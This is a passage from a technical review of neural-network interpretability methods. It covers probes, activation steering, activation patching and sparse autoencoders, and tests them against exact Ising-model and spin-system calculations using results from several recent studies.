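In an Ising model at equilibrium, clamping a spin has the same effect on the rest of the system as observing it. Lauritzen (2013) gives this rule for undirected graphs in *Causal Inference from Graphical Models*, with ferromagnetism as the example. Clamping $h$ at −1 sets $h = -1$ in every energy term that contains it and leaves the other terms unchanged. So each configuration of the remaining spins keeps the joint weight it had with $h = -1$, and dividing these weights by their sum gives the conditional distribution.

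Lauritzen also allows softer interventions, which multiply the weight by a new factor. An external field $B$ on $h$ contributes the factor $e^{Bh}$ and changes the log-odds of $h$ by $2B$. With $s_1$ and $s_2$ held up, a field of −2 moves the log-odds from 2 to −2, which replaces the probability 0.881 with 0.119. Clamping is equivalent to an infinitely strong field, so in a magnet the three references differ only in the strength of the field on $h$.

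Intervening on a variable and observing it can differ in kind in a directed model, where each variable's probability depends on its direct causes. An intervention deletes the variable's factor and leaves the others unchanged, so it affects the variable's consequences but not its causes. An observation gives evidence about both the causes and the consequences.

The three-spin chain shows the difference. At $K = 0.5$, the processes below all produce the same joint probabilities for $s_1$, $h$ and $s_3$:

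| Process | Clamp $s_1$ up: probability that $s_3$ is up | Clamp $h$ up: probability that $s_1$ is up |
|---|---|---|
| Magnet at equilibrium | 0.607 | 0.731 |
| $h$ causes $s_1$ and $s_3$ | 0.5 | 0.731 |
| $s_1$ causes $h$, which causes $s_3$ | 0.607 | 0.5 |
| Observing instead of clamping (any of these processes) | 0.607 | 0.731 |

If $h$ is a common cause of $s_1$ and $s_3$, forcing $s_1$ up doesn't change the distribution of $h$, so the probability that $s_3$ is up stays at 0.5. The two spins are confounded, meaning that the unobserved $h$ makes them correlate although neither affects the other.

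Lauritzen and Richardson (2002), in *Chain graph models and their causal interpretations*, worked out when an undirected edge can have a causal meaning. A chain graph can have both directed and undirected edges, and an Ising model is one with only undirected edges. *Causal Inference Under Interference And Network Uncertainty* (2019) summarises their interpretation, in which the undirected part describes the equilibrium of a process with feedback. A Gibbs sampler, a program that redraws one variable at a time given the others, can generate that equilibrium. An intervention replaces one line of the program. For the star, "redraw $h$ given its neighbours" becomes "set $h$ to −1", and the lines for the visible spins stay the same.

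The agreement between clamping and observing depends on this kind of process. Green (2001), in *Contribution to discussion of paper by Lauritzen and Richardson*, pointed out that the agreement holds for ordinary Gibbs samplers but can fail if a process runs differently forwards and backwards in time, or if the random disturbances to different variables are correlated. Updating variables in blocks can also break it. Suppose a program redraws two neighbouring spins together from their joint distribution at $K = 0.5$ and then overwrites the first with +1. The second spin points up with probability 0.5, whereas the probability is 0.731 if the first spin is observed to be up. Without the overwriting, the program produces the usual Ising distribution.

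The testbed therefore can't show whether a network distinguishes setting a variable from observing it. The training snapshots are the same for a magnet and for a hidden common cause, and in the magnet, setting a spin and observing it give the same answer anyway. *Every LWF and AMP chain graph originates from a set of causal models* makes the related, more general point that the independences in chain graphs can also arise from directed models combined with selective sampling. Testing the distinction would require a directed process and training data that include interventions, with the input marking when a variable has been set.

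### How far a belief can move a prediction

Since $b$ lies between 0 and 1, no belief about $h$ can move the prediction for $s_3$ outside the range from 0.269 to 0.731. For other couplings, the upper limit is $1/(1+e^{-2K})$.

Suppose a steering vector, a fixed vector the experimenter adds to the activations, raises the prediction to 0.95. Solving the formula for $b$ gives 1.47, which is not a probability. The vector must have done something besides changing the belief, such as pushing the output towards "up" directly. An experimenter who checked only that the prediction went up would have considered this a very successful edit.

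A prediction inside the range is weak evidence that the edit acted by changing the belief. An experimenter can usually scale a vector until the prediction for $s_3$ is 0.324, whatever the vector represents. This prediction is the only number available for the test, so if it is used to choose the scale, it can't also test how the edit worked.

If a fourth visible spin $s_4$ is also a neighbour of $h$ with $K = 0.5$, the same edit has to move the prediction for $s_4$ from 0.676 to 0.324 without further scaling. If its coupling to $h$ is 1 instead, the prediction should go from 0.790 to 0.210. A vector that lowers every output by the same amount will fail the test when the couplings are unequal.

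The edit should also change how strongly the two predictions depend on each other. Until $h$ is certain, $s_3$ is evidence about $h$ and therefore about $s_4$. With both couplings at 0.5, the exact values are:

| Belief that $h$ is up | Probability that $s_3$ is up | $s_4$ up, if $s_3$ is up | $s_4$ up, if $s_3$ is down | Correlation of $s_3$ and $s_4$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.607 | 0.393 | 0.214 |
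| 0.881 | 0.676 | 0.709 | 0.607 | 0.102 |
| 0.119 | 0.324 | 0.393 | 0.291 | 0.102 |
| 1 | 0.731 | 0.731 | 0.731 | 0 |

Once $h$ is certain, $s_3$ gives no further information about $s_4$, so their correlation is zero. This case is a poor test because a trained network has never been in such a state. Even four visible spins pointing up only raise the belief to 0.982. Moving the belief from 0.881 to 0.5 is a fairer test, because a belief of 0.5 occurs in training whenever $s_1$ and $s_2$ disagree. This change should raise the correlation from 0.102 to 0.214.

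### Joint shifts in a common-cause task

In *Small Transformers Track Bayesian Evidence for Latent Common Causes*, Mohammadpour and Franke (2026) ran a test of this kind, which they call a joint dependency intervention. Their data come from a two-valued cause with two effects, each agreeing with the cause with probability $p$. This is a directed version of the three-spin chain. The data have three contexts, each with its own set of symbols. The values of $p$ in these contexts are 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9, which correspond to couplings of 0.42, 0.69 and 1.10.

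Each training example lists the cause and its two effects in random order, so the network sometimes receives the cause first and sometimes has to predict it from one or both effects. In one context per network, the researchers removed the cause from the training signal whenever it followed both effects, so the network never trained directly on that case. They trained 45 transformers with 4,051 parameters each, using 15 random seeds for each held-out context.

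In these networks, a single attention layer averages the vectors of the symbols received so far. The average contains a direction that points one way if the effects favour a positive cause, the other way if they favour a negative one, and is near zero if they disagree. Mohammadpour and Franke added multiples of this direction to the activations after one effect had arrived. They then compared the log-odds of the cause, $\Lambda_X$, with those of the other effect, $\Lambda_Y$. Bayes' rule requires

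$$\tanh(\Lambda_Y/2) = (2p-1)\,\tanh(\Lambda_X/2) ,$$

which is the message formula of belief propagation, since $2p - 1 = \tanh K$.

The two predictions followed this curve over the whole range of edits, most closely at $p = 0.9$. The range matters because a cruder network could match the curve at a single point. With $p = 0.9$ and one positive effect, the other effect should be positive with probability 0.82. If an edit doubles the log-odds of the cause, this should rise to 0.890. A network that also doubled the log-odds of the other effect would predict 0.954, above the limit of 0.9.

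The edit also showed how the networks combine evidence. Two agreeing effects should give twice the log-odds of one, but the belief direction has the same length in both cases. Most of the doubling comes from the final normalisation step, which divides the activations by their overall size, because that size is smaller after two effects. The same edit therefore moved the log-odds of the cause further after two effects than after one, by the factor expected from the normalisation. In the held-out context, the size shrank only 67% as much, and the log-odds after two agreeing effects fell short of the exact value.

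This is good evidence that one internal quantity controls both predictions as Bayes' rule requires. However, unlike $h$, the cause appears as a symbol in the training data and the network learns to predict it, so the belief about the cause is also one of the network's outputs. For future work, Mohammadpour and Franke suggest variables that are never observed. They also note that their setup cannot recover the precise causal role of the cause, for the reason shown in the table of three processes above.

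### Changing one belief among several

With several hidden spins, "replace the belief about $h_1$" is ambiguous. In the 4×4 lattice with the hidden block, suppose the network predicts the third spin of the top row, which lies above $h_2$. Both visible neighbours of $h_1$ point up, as does the visible spin to the right of $h_2$, while the top-right corner points down. $h_3$ and $h_4$ each have one visible neighbour pointing up and one pointing down. At $K = 0.5$, the posterior probability of pointing up is 0.925 for $h_1$ and 0.866 for $h_2$, and the exact probability that the predicted spin points up is 0.669.

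Suppose an edit sets the network's probability that $h_1$ is down to 1. If the network uses this as information about the lattice, the probability for $h_2$ should drop to 0.451 and the prediction to 0.477. If the edit changes only the probability for $h_1$ and leaves the one for $h_2$ fixed, the prediction should stay at 0.669. An experimenter has to choose between these two reference values before the experiment, because otherwise almost any result will seem to confirm some hypothesis.

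The ambiguity disappears when the posterior over all the hidden variables is a product of separate posteriors. Ehrlich, Baltieri and colleagues (2026), in *Beliefs in Feedback*, built processes with this property. Two simulated agents, each with its own hidden state, take turns, and each agent's output sets the rules for the other's next action. The network receives both outputs. If the agents' hidden states start independent, the exact beliefs about them stay independent after any history. The main experiments pair an agent derived from the three-state process Mess3 with a two-state agent.

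The researchers trained four-layer transformers on sequences of eight steps. They then edited the activations to replace the belief about one agent with the exact belief from another sequence, leaving the belief about the other agent unchanged. To find the direction for the edit, they fitted the activations as a linear function of the exact beliefs, whereas an ordinary probe predicts beliefs from activations. They report that this was crucial, because probes sometimes pick out weak directions that correlate with the belief but have little effect on the output. The least-squares probe for birth years in Llama-2-7B failed in much the same way.

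They compared the edited output with three exact predictions, one for the original beliefs, one for the single replaced belief and one for the whole donor sequence. Over five seeds, the edit removed about 98% of the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the unedited output and the single-replacement prediction. Edits that mixed the old and new beliefs in intermediate proportions removed between 81% and 99% of the corresponding divergence, so the output changed gradually, as it should.

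An edit can score 98% and still leave a noticeable error in the prediction, because the divergence grows roughly with the square of the error. In the star, an edit that should move the prediction from 0.676 to 0.324 would score 98% if it reached only 0.372, which is 86% of the way. It would still score 95% if it stopped at 0.40. Reporting the predictions alongside the score would make such shortfalls visible.

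The location of the edit limits the conclusion further. Ehrlich and colleagues edited the activations after the last transformer layer, where only the final normalisation and the output layer remain. The result shows that the output layer converts the stored beliefs into correct joint predictions, one agent at a time. It can't show whether the network would carry an edited belief forward and update it when the next symbol arrives, or whether the edited activations hold beliefs rather than predictions the network has already computed.

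### Whether later steps use the edited value

In the star with four visible spins, an experimenter can test whether a network updates an edited belief by replacing the belief after $s_2$ and then supplying $s_3$. Suppose the edit changes the belief from 0.881 to 0.119 and $s_3$ points up. A network that updates the edited belief should move it to 0.269 and predict that $s_4$ points up with probability 0.393. A network that ignores the edit will predict 0.709. There is no reason to expect an edit that only forces the next output down to produce 0.393 one step later.

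In *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026) tested updating in a task without probabilities. Each prompt gives a starting state and a list of moves. A state has a visible part, which depends only on which moves occurred, and a hidden bit, which also depends on their order. The researchers used two sets of rules, from the quaternion group $Q_8$ and the dihedral group $D_8$, and fine-tuned the language model Qwen2.5-Coder-7B to write out the state after every move.

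At the token for the current hidden bit, they shifted a 16-dimensional part of the activations from its average for one value of the bit towards its average for the other, leaving the written token unchanged. They scored only cases in which the next move leads to different bits from the original and edited states. The model's next bit was the one that follows from the edited state in 80% of cases for $Q_8$ and 91% for $D_8$, compared with about 2% for edits of the same rank in random directions.

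Two controls make it unlikely that the edit simply inserted an answer. In one control, the researchers changed the next move and kept the edited state, and the predicted bit usually changed as the rule required. In the other, they copied the activations from a real example whose next bit was wrong for the current move. For $Q_8$, the model followed the current move in 80% of these cases and the copied example's continuation in 20%. The result held in a second model, Mistral-7B, with agreement of 93% and 94%.

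The register in this experiment is an easier case than a hidden spin. The training text contained the correct hidden bit after every move, which directly encouraged the model to store it at a known token. The bit is also either right or wrong, whereas an edit to the star can partly succeed and give 0.5 instead of 0.393.

Shih and colleagues then compared the register edit with a steering vector built by averaging the outputs of selected attention heads. On held-out $Q_8$ examples, the vector produced the desired next state 64% of the time, not far below the register edit's rate. But only 6% to 13% of the vector's squared length lay in the register's 16 dimensions, so it changed the activations mostly in other directions. Its success alone therefore did not show that it wrote to the register.

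### Information that the network holds but does not send

Transformers can keep several copies of the same information, so editing one copy may have no effect. When a transformer predicts $s_4$, it can read a stored belief about $h$ from the position of $s_2$, or it can recompute that belief from $s_1$ and $s_2$. If it recomputes the belief, replacing the stored copy does not change the prediction, even if a probe decodes that copy perfectly.

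Changing only what one position reads from another can show whether a network updates a stored belief about the hidden spin or reads each earlier spin directly. For example, if the first three spins of the star all point up, the exact probability that $s_4$ points up is 0.709. An experimenter can then replace what the position of $s_3$ reads from the position of $s_2$ with activations from a second input, in which $s_1$ points down and $s_2$ up. If the network stores its belief at the position of $s_2$, it will start from a probability of 0.5 that the hidden spin points up, add the evidence from $s_3$ and predict 0.607 for $s_4$. If it takes only the value of $s_2$ from that position and reads $s_1$ directly, the prediction will stay at 0.709.

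In *Represented Is Not Computed*, Darade and Thorat (2026) used this design on an arithmetic task. Their transformers receive a number $N$, a base $B$ and a digit position $D$, and output that digit of $N$ in base $B$, which is $\lfloor N/B^D \rfloor \bmod B$. Three ten-layer networks answered an average of 99.83% of held-out questions correctly.

The formula suggests computing $B^D$ first and then dividing $N$ by it. Linear probes at the token for $D$ seemed to confirm this order, with an $R^2$ of 1.00 for $B^D$ and 0.96 for the quotient. A linear fit from the raw values of $N$, $B$ and $D$ reached only 0.25 and 0.50, so a linear dependence on the raw inputs did not explain the result. But probes also recovered these quantities well in untrained networks, in some cases nearly as well as after training.

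The researchers then replaced what the output positions read from the $D$ token with the corresponding information from another question, at every layer:

| What differed in the other question | Answers that stayed the same | Answers that changed to those of the other question |
|---|---|---|
| $N$ only | 100% | 0% |
| $B$ only | 100% | 0% |
| $D$ only | 0% | 99.84% |

If the output positions had read the quotient from this token, changing $N$ or $B$ would have changed the answer too. They read only the digit position from it, although its activations contained much more. Another search, for the attention connections the task requires, found mostly separate routes for $N$, $B$ and $D$ that meet at the output. Darade and Thorat did not work out what happens there, so the network may still compute the quotient at that point.

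Replacing the same information at only one layer gave a less clear result. It switched 67.6% of answers to those of the other question (43% to 81% across the three networks). Someone who tested only that layer in the network with the lowest rate might have concluded that the token hardly mattered.

*When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* reports a more extreme case. The researchers gave language models prompts containing ten examples of a task, such as English-to-Spanish translation, with the answers either correctly paired or shuffled. They then copied the activation at the last token from the correct prompt into the shuffled one. Copying it at one chosen layer produced less than 2% of the gain from copying it at that layer and all later ones.

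The models may still have an internal record of the task despite this result. The full copy had to succeed because it includes the last layer, whose activation determines the output. The single copy left the earlier tokens unchanged, so later layers could still read the shuffled examples from them. Shih and colleagues leave open the possibility that the information is elsewhere or spread over several activations. In a fully enumerable Ising task, an experimenter could settle this by copying more and more positions and layers until the prediction reached the exact target.

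Tasks with one clear register can still differ in how much the register edit's effect depends on a single component. For $Q_8$, removing one attention connection eliminated 94% of the effect. For $D_8$, no single component accounted for more than 24%, although the register was still compact, and the edit reached its full effect with two dimensions, compared with one for $Q_8$.

### Edited states that no input produces

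Copies cause a second problem. Suppose that an edit writes a belief of 0.119 into a network that has received two upward spins. This belief normally occurs whenever both spins point down. But other activations still encode that both spins point up, and no input produces that combination, so training has never determined what the later layers should do with it. A Bayes-optimal network may respond with 0.324, 0.676 or something else and still make perfect predictions on real data.

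A failed edit is therefore weaker evidence than a successful one. Success in an unfamiliar state suggests that the later layers use the edited belief, while failure may only mean that the state disrupted them. The same caution applies to experiments that delete information. Darade and Thorat point out that blocking an attention route can put a network in an unnatural state, and they relied on replacement from other questions for their main result.

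Edits can work well on some networks even when they combine beliefs that no history could produce together. In *Beliefs in Feedback*, edits that combined a new belief about one agent with the old belief about the other scored about 98%, although the two beliefs generally could not occur together after any history. Usually, no history could produce the partly mixed beliefs either. These networks seem to have learned a general rule for turning beliefs into predictions, at least in their last step.

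Two of the processes in the same study behaved differently. Both contained another type of two-state agent, in which one symbol always accompanies a return to the starting state. In one, the edits scored 74% and 90%, depending on which agent's belief the researchers replaced. In the other, they scored 69% and −41%. The negative score means that the edit left the output further from the target than no edit would have. Removing the part of the edit that overlapped with the other agent's belief raised the −41% to 14%, so the original edit had partly overwritten the wrong belief. Overlap doesn't explain the failures in general, because processes with successful edits had similar amounts of it. Ehrlich and colleagues leave the cause open. Repeating the edits with only pairs of beliefs that can occur together would show whether impossible combinations contribute to the failures.

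A large edit can also take a network outside its normal range. The steering vectors that worked in *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* were 77 times as long as the typical difference between the two prompts' activations in Qwen, where they produced 54% of the full effect, and 26 times as long in Llama, where they produced 82%. Scaled down to the length of the typical difference, they produced less than 2%. In Qwen, three other directions of the same length as the original vectors, including a vector for a different task, worked at least as well as the intended one. In Llama, only the intended direction had a substantial effect.

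For the star, at least one test avoids both kinds of unnatural state. Swapping the first two spins, from up–down to down–up, leaves the belief at 0.5 and every later prediction unchanged. If copying the component along the belief direction between these two inputs changes the prediction for $s_3$, the direction contains something other than the belief. Copying the component from an input with two up spins into either mixed input should move the prediction from 0.5 to 0.676. This edit is no larger than the difference between two states that both occur in training.

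## Finding known physical quantities without labels

An experimenter has to choose a target variable before fitting a probe or making an edit. Nobody has a complete list of the variables in a large network, so researchers also use methods that search for them without labels. The Ising model is a good test of these methods because physicists already know which summaries of a configuration matter and can calculate them exactly.

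### Magnetisation and energy

The two main summaries are the total magnetisation $M$, which is the sum of all the spins, and the energy $E$. With $J = 1$, the energy is the number of neighbouring pairs that disagree minus the number that agree.

All the spins are visible in the experiments below, so the target is a summary of the input and not a hidden spin. If an external field $B$ (already multiplied by inverse temperature) pushes every spin up, a configuration has probability

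$$P(s) = \frac{1}{Z}\exp(-KE + BM) .$$

$E$ and $M$ therefore contain all the information a configuration carries about $K$ and $B$. Without a field, the best estimate of a configuration's temperature depends only on its energy.

Magnetisation and energy are useful for predicting different things. Consider a 16×16 lattice whose opposite edges join, which gives 256 spins and 512 neighbouring pairs. Suppose eight adjacent rows point up and the other eight point down. The magnetisation is 0, so a randomly chosen spin points up with probability 0.5. But only 32 pairs disagree, so the energy is −448 and a randomly chosen pair agrees with probability 0.94. At the critical temperature, 256 spins of an infinite lattice have an average energy of −362. The striped lattice has a lower energy than this, which suggests the ordered phase, but its magnetisation suggests the disordered one.

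Most snapshots do not separate the two as clearly, so a high correlation can mean very little. At very low temperature, nearly every snapshot has all its spins up or all its spins down. Any weighted sum of the spins then has a correlation close to 1 or −1 with the magnetisation $M$, unless the weights cancel, so even a neuron with random weights would seem to have learned magnetisation.

Energy is harder to find by accident. Reversing every spin leaves $E$ unchanged but reverses the sign of every weighted sum of the spins. If each configuration and its reversal are equally common in the data, no such sum correlates with energy. An untrained network may still compute part of the energy, so the raw-input and untrained-network controls used for probes are needed here too.

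### A network with three neurons

Carrasquilla and Melko (2016), in *Machine learning phases of matter*, trained a network with 100 hidden neurons to label snapshots as low- or high-temperature. It labelled 94% of test snapshots correctly on a 10×10 lattice and up to 99% on a 40×40 lattice. To explain how the network did this, they wrote down a much smaller network by hand.

Its three hidden neurons receive only the average magnetisation $m = M/N$, where $N$ is the number of spins, and each switches on when $m$ passes a threshold. With a small positive number $\epsilon$, the conditions are $m > \epsilon$ for $n_1$, $m < -\epsilon$ for $n_2$ and $m > -\epsilon$ for $n_3$. Each neuron has the value 1 when on and 0 when off, and the output scores are

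$$\text{low} = 2n_1 + n_2 - n_3, \qquad \text{high} = -2n_1 - 2n_2 + n_3 .$$

If most spins point up, $n_1$ and $n_3$ are on, and the low-temperature score is higher, at 1 versus −1. If most point down, only $n_2$ is on, and the low-temperature score is again higher, at 1 versus −2. In a mixed snapshot, only $n_3$ is on, and the high-temperature score is higher, at 1 versus −1.

Carrasquilla and Melko then trained an ordinary network with three hidden neurons on a 30×30 lattice. During training, the total input to each neuron changed from a random function of the spins to one approximately linear in $m$. This is stronger evidence for the hand-written explanation than matching accuracy would be. However, the small network had few alternatives, because each hidden neuron receives a weighted sum of spins, and three such sums are far too few to compute the products of neighbouring spins that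 energy requires.

They also gave the 100-neuron network snapshots from a triangular lattice, where each spin has six neighbours. The crossing point of its two outputs gave a critical temperature of 3.636, and the hand-written network gave 3.634. The exact value is 3.641. This result doesn't prove that the large network uses magnetisation, even though the neighbour structure had changed. A rule based on how often neighbours agree might also have transferred fairly well, because the average product of neighbouring spins at the critical point is similar on the two lattices, at 0.707 on the square one and 0.667 on the triangular one.

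### Separating energy from magnetisation

Manning-Coe, Gliozzi and colleagues (2025), in *Grokking vs. Learning*, trained a convolutional network, which applies the same small filters across the lattice, to label 16×16 snapshots as ordered or disordered. They designed the set of 300 training snapshots to include some from the ordered phase with unusually low magnetisation, which can be classified correctly by their energy but not by their magnetisation. Simulations that update one spin at a time often get stuck in such states, and the striped lattice above is an extreme example.

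The researchers wanted to know whether a network that groks learns the same features as one that learns steadily. A network groks when it fits its training data early but predicts new data well only after a long delay. They multiplied the initial weights by a constant, which produced grokking once the constant reached about 3. They then correlated the input to each neuron with energy, magnetisation and absolute magnetisation.

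In both kinds of network, every neuron in the final layer had a perfect positive or negative correlation with energy. For every random starting point, most neurons in the second convolutional layer and the fully connected layer also correlated more with energy than with the other two quantities. The labels gave only the phase, so the networks learned to track energy without being trained on it directly.

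This is good evidence against magnetisation, but it doesn't rule out every alternative to energy. A network that counted agreement between diagonal neighbours would also call the striped lattice ordered, because 448 of its 512 diagonal pairs agree. Snapshots with some checkerboard order would separate these two explanations, because in a checkerboard all diagonal neighbours agree and all adjacent ones disagree. The result also doesn't show that networks generally prefer energy, because Manning-Coe and colleagues chose both the data and the architecture to favour it.

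The study also tracked the correlations during training. In the grokking networks, the representation of energy did not improve during the delay before test accuracy rose. The weight updates in that period mainly shrank all the weights towards zero. The representation developed only when test accuracy rose, and it kept improving after accuracy had stopped changing. Networks trained on modular addition, the study's other task, did build up their features during the delay. An experimenter therefore can't assume that a network is gradually learning the relevant variable while its accuracy is flat.

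Hutchison and Yevick (2025), in *Grokking in the Ising Model*, used energy as the label. They sorted 4,000 lattices of 8×8 spins into four energy ranges and trained a fully connected network to predict each lattice's range. Accuracy on new lattices stayed near 0.55 while the network overfitted, then rose to about 0.83. As accuracy rose, many weights fell close to zero, especially in the deeper layers, and the activations separated into clusters that matched the four ranges.

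The training labels were the energy ranges, so those clusters show only that the network learned its labels. Hutchison and Yevick report effectively identical results with ranges defined by magnetisation instead. Therefore, neither the delay nor the sparse weights can reveal which quantity a network has learned.

A more informative test set consists of the training lattices with five random spins reversed in each and their energy ranges recalculated. Reversing five isolated spins in a completely aligned lattice raises its energy by 40, more than the spacing of 32 between ranges, but reduces its magnetisation only from 64 to 54. The reversals moved about 52% of the lattices into another range, so a network whose predictions didn't change would have scored at most about 48%. The trained network scored 79%, which suggests that it responds to changes in energy, although the test doesn't measure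 how well a rule based on magnetisation would have scored.

### When autoencoders learn each quantity

An autoencoder is a network that compresses its input into a few numbers, called the latent representation, and then reconstructs the input from them. It needs no labels, so the experimenter doesn't tell it which summaries to keep. In *Interpreting learning dynamics of autoencoders*, Weinmann and Klopotek (2026) trained 972 of them on 16×16 snapshots from temperatures close to the transition. They varied the network's depth and width, the learning rate, and the size of the latent representation (1, 8 or 64 numbers).

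The reconstruction error shows what the early networks were doing. With spins coded as 0 and 1, an output that ignores the input and is 0.5 everywhere has a mean squared error of 0.25. An output that is uniform but adjusts to each snapshot does best if it equals the fraction of up spins, $(1+m)/2$. Its error is then

$$\frac{1+m}{2}\cdot\frac{1-m}{2} = \frac{1-m^2}{4} .$$

For the snapshots in this study, a uniform output that matches the magnetisation has an average error of about 0.1. Many of the networks stayed near that error for a while, and their outputs at this stage were almost uniform. They had learned the magnetisation but nothing about where the up spins were.

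In a typical run with eight latent numbers, boundaries between up and down regions began to appear after about 1,000 training steps. The output energies, which had depended only on the output magnetisation, then spread out. The network reproduced large regions first and smaller ones later. It never fully resolved the smallest, so its output energies stayed between −512 and −350, while the input energies reached 0. Around the time the boundaries appeared, the error in the magnetisation started to rise again. Weinmann and Klopotek attribute this trade-off to the small latent representation, because it weakened when they used more latent numbers.

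The correlation between similarity in magnetisation and similarity in latent representation across snapshots was high between about 100 and 1,000 steps and fell afterwards. During that period, it persisted when the output was repeatedly fed back into the network, so the ordering by magnetisation was stable. The latent representation was also ordered by energy, but only because magnetisation and energy are related in the data. An experimenter who examined the network after 700 steps and compared it only with energy might have concluded that it had learned energy, although its outputs contained no boundaries.

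Later in training, the correlation with energy dropped to slightly below zero. Weinmann and Klopotek suggest that the network represents energy through averages at several scales rather than along its own dimension. Their measure is weak evidence for this because it uses distances across all eight latent numbers. One dimension could encode the energy precisely and still barely affect those distances if the others varied more. A direct test would be to fit a regression that predicts energy from the latent numbers and score it on new snapshots.

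Some of the deepest networks learned neither quantity. With 16 layers on each side and a fast learning rate, they produced the same output for every snapshot. A search for features in such a network should fail, and that failure would not be evidence against the search method.

### Sparse autoencoders on quantum spins

A sparse autoencoder works on the activations of another network. Researchers use it because a network may store more features than its activations have dimensions, by giving the features overlapping directions. For each activation vector $a$, the sparse autoencoder computes a longer list of numbers $z_k$, most of them zero, and reconstructs the vector as

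$$a \approx b + \sum_k z_k f_k ,$$

where $f_k$ is the direction of feature $k$ and $b$ is a constant vector. Training minimises the squared reconstruction error plus $\lambda \sum_k |z_k|$. A larger $\lambda$ forces more of the $z_k$ to zero. The experimenter supplies only activations, and afterwards has to work out what each feature means.

*Mechanistic Interpretability and Causal Feature Steering of Neural Quantum States* (Qi and Earls, 2026) applies this method to transformers that represent quantum magnets. Its main system is a ring of 40 spins. The coupling $J = 1$ favours aligned neighbours, as in the classical model, while a transverse field of strength $h$ favours quantum superpositions of up and down. The ring is ordered when $h < J$ and disordered when $h > J$.

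A quantum state assigns each configuration a complex number, called its amplitude, whose squared magnitude is the probability of measuring that configuration. The transformer outputs next-spin probabilities and also the phases of the amplitudes, which have no classical counterpart. It learns by minimising the energy of the whole state, without a dataset of snapshots. That energy includes the effect of the transverse field, so it cannot be calculated from a single configuration, unlike the energy of a classical Ising model.

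The sparse autoencoder had 256 features for activations with 64 dimensions. Qi and Earls averaged each feature over the 40 positions and looked for the one that correlated best with a physical quantity:

| Transverse field | Quantity | Size of the best correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 (disordered) | Magnetisation | 0.99 |
| 1.0 (critical) | Absolute magnetisation | 0.98 |
| 0.5 (ordered) | Agreement between spins half the ring apart | 0.97 |

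These values are too large to come from picking the best of 256 features, since the best of 256 unrelated features would reach a correlation of only about 0.02 with 20,000 independent configurations. In an untrained network, the best correlation with magnetisation was 0.16, so training changed what the sparse autoencoder could find. The method also worked on a two-dimensional quantum antiferromagnet, where neighbouring spins tend to point in opposite directions. It found a feature with a correlation of 0.97 with the staggered magnetisation, which is the magnetisation calculated with the sign flipped on every other site.

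However, the averaging step makes ordinary magnetisation easy to find. If a feature is on whenever a single spin is up, its average over the ring is the fraction of up spins, so the 0.99 does not show that the network represents the magnetisation of the whole ring at any one position. The absolute magnetisation is more convincing because averaging a feature that depends on only one spin cannot produce it.

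In the ordered phase, the half-ring agreement has a close rival. If $C(r)$ is the average product of spins $r$ sites apart, then

$$m^2 = \frac{1}{40}\sum_{r=0}^{39} C(r) .$$

The half-ring agreement $C(20)$ is one of these 40 terms, and most of the terms are similar in an ordered ring, so the feature could track $m^2$ instead. To separate the two, an experimenter could compare a ring of 20 up spins followed by 20 down spins with one of alternating blocks of 10. Both have $m = 0$, but $C(20)$ is −1 in the first and +1 in the second. Qi and Earls do not claim that features and physical quantities correspond one to one.

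They also tested whether the features affect the network's predictions. They multiplied the best feature by a factor, reconstructed the activations after the last transformer layer, and calculated the resulting quantum state. The matching quantity changed smoothly and always in the same direction, while the energy changed by less than 0.02%. They reweighted configurations sampled from the original network, which is reliable only for modest edits. In the range they used, the effective sample size stayed above 90% of the original number of samples.

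Qi and Earls interpret the nearly constant energy as a sign that the edit affected only its target. But the network was trained to find the state of lowest energy, and near a minimum any small change to the state alters the energy only in proportion to the square of that change, while magnetisation can change in direct proportion. Many small edits would therefore shift some quantity and barely change the energy. Rescaling other features until they changed the state by the same amount would show whether the chosen feature changes the energy unusually little.

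There was also no exact value to compare the size of the effect with. In the disordered phase, a direction that only made every spin more likely to point up would also raise the magnetisation smoothly. The test would be stricter with a calculated expected response to the edit, as with the edits tested against exact conditionals.

### The consensus direction as a latent variable

Researchers who search for individual hidden spins assume that a network should represent those spins. In the essay *Conditional on Long-Range Signal, Ising Still Factors Locally*, John Wentworth, who studies how agents form abstractions, offers another candidate, the consensus direction in which most spins point. On a large lattice in the ordered phase, an observer who sees one region can infer this direction and use it to predict a region far away, and the first region's other details barely improve the prediction.

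For example, the average magnetisation of a large square lattice at $K = 0.5$ is 0.911 in the consensus direction. If one spin points up, a very distant spin points up with probability 0.915. If the observer knows that the consensus is up, the probability is 0.956, whichever way the first spin points. The two distant spins are therefore independent given the consensus, as the visible spins in the star are given the hidden spin.

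Wentworth treats this independence as standard. His new claim is that, once the consensus is known, the remaining probabilities still have approximately the original local form. This isn't obvious, because the condition that most spins point up involves every spin at once. If that condition could not be broken into local terms, the observer would have to consider the whole lattice to predict one small part.

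The argument starts from the distribution of $M$, which has one peak for each consensus direction. With $N$ spins, the distance between the peaks grows in proportion to $N$. Within a peak, distant regions are independent, so the width grows only as $\sqrt N$. Wentworth then looks for the distribution that stays as close as possible to the original while having the average magnetisation of the upper peak. It has the form

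$$P'(s) = \frac{1}{Z'}\exp\Big(K\sum_{(i,j)} s_i s_j + \frac{1}{\nu}\sum_i s_i\Big) ,$$

where $\nu$ is much larger than $\sqrt N$ and much smaller than $N$. The added term barely changes across one peak but differs enormously between the two, so nearly all the probability ends up in the upper peak. It is also a sum of terms for single spins, exactly like a weak external field, so the distribution keeps its local form.

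With 10,000 spins at $K = 0.5$, the peaks are near +9,100 and −9,100, each roughly 100 wide. If $\nu = 1{,}000$, the added term changes probabilities by about 10% across the width of a peak and by a factor of about 80 million from one peak to the other.

The essay calls the proof hand-wavy and never defines how close the approximation has to be. The argument also requires the peaks to be far apart compared with their widths, which is hardly true for a lattice of 16 spins. At the critical temperature, fluctuations in $M$ grow as fast as the typical size of $M$, so no suitable $\nu$ exists even on a large lattice. Wentworth says that systems without such a separation of scales probably need a different structure. A reader comments that inferring the consensus from one region also requires ruling out a temperature or field that varies across the lattice.

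The consensus has an advantage over an individual hidden spin as a "true" latent variable. In the three-leaf star, a model without the hidden spin fits the visible data equally well, so a good network may not need to represent it. The consensus doesn't depend on any one spin. Observers who see different large regions will almost always agree on it, and they need it to predict distant spins well. A label-free method that finds the consensus but none of the hidden spins in a network trained on a cold lattice hasn't necessarily failed.

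However, the consensus helps little in predicting a spin whose neighbours are mostly known. For such a spin, the posterior of an adjacent hidden spin can matter more.

### When a correlation counts

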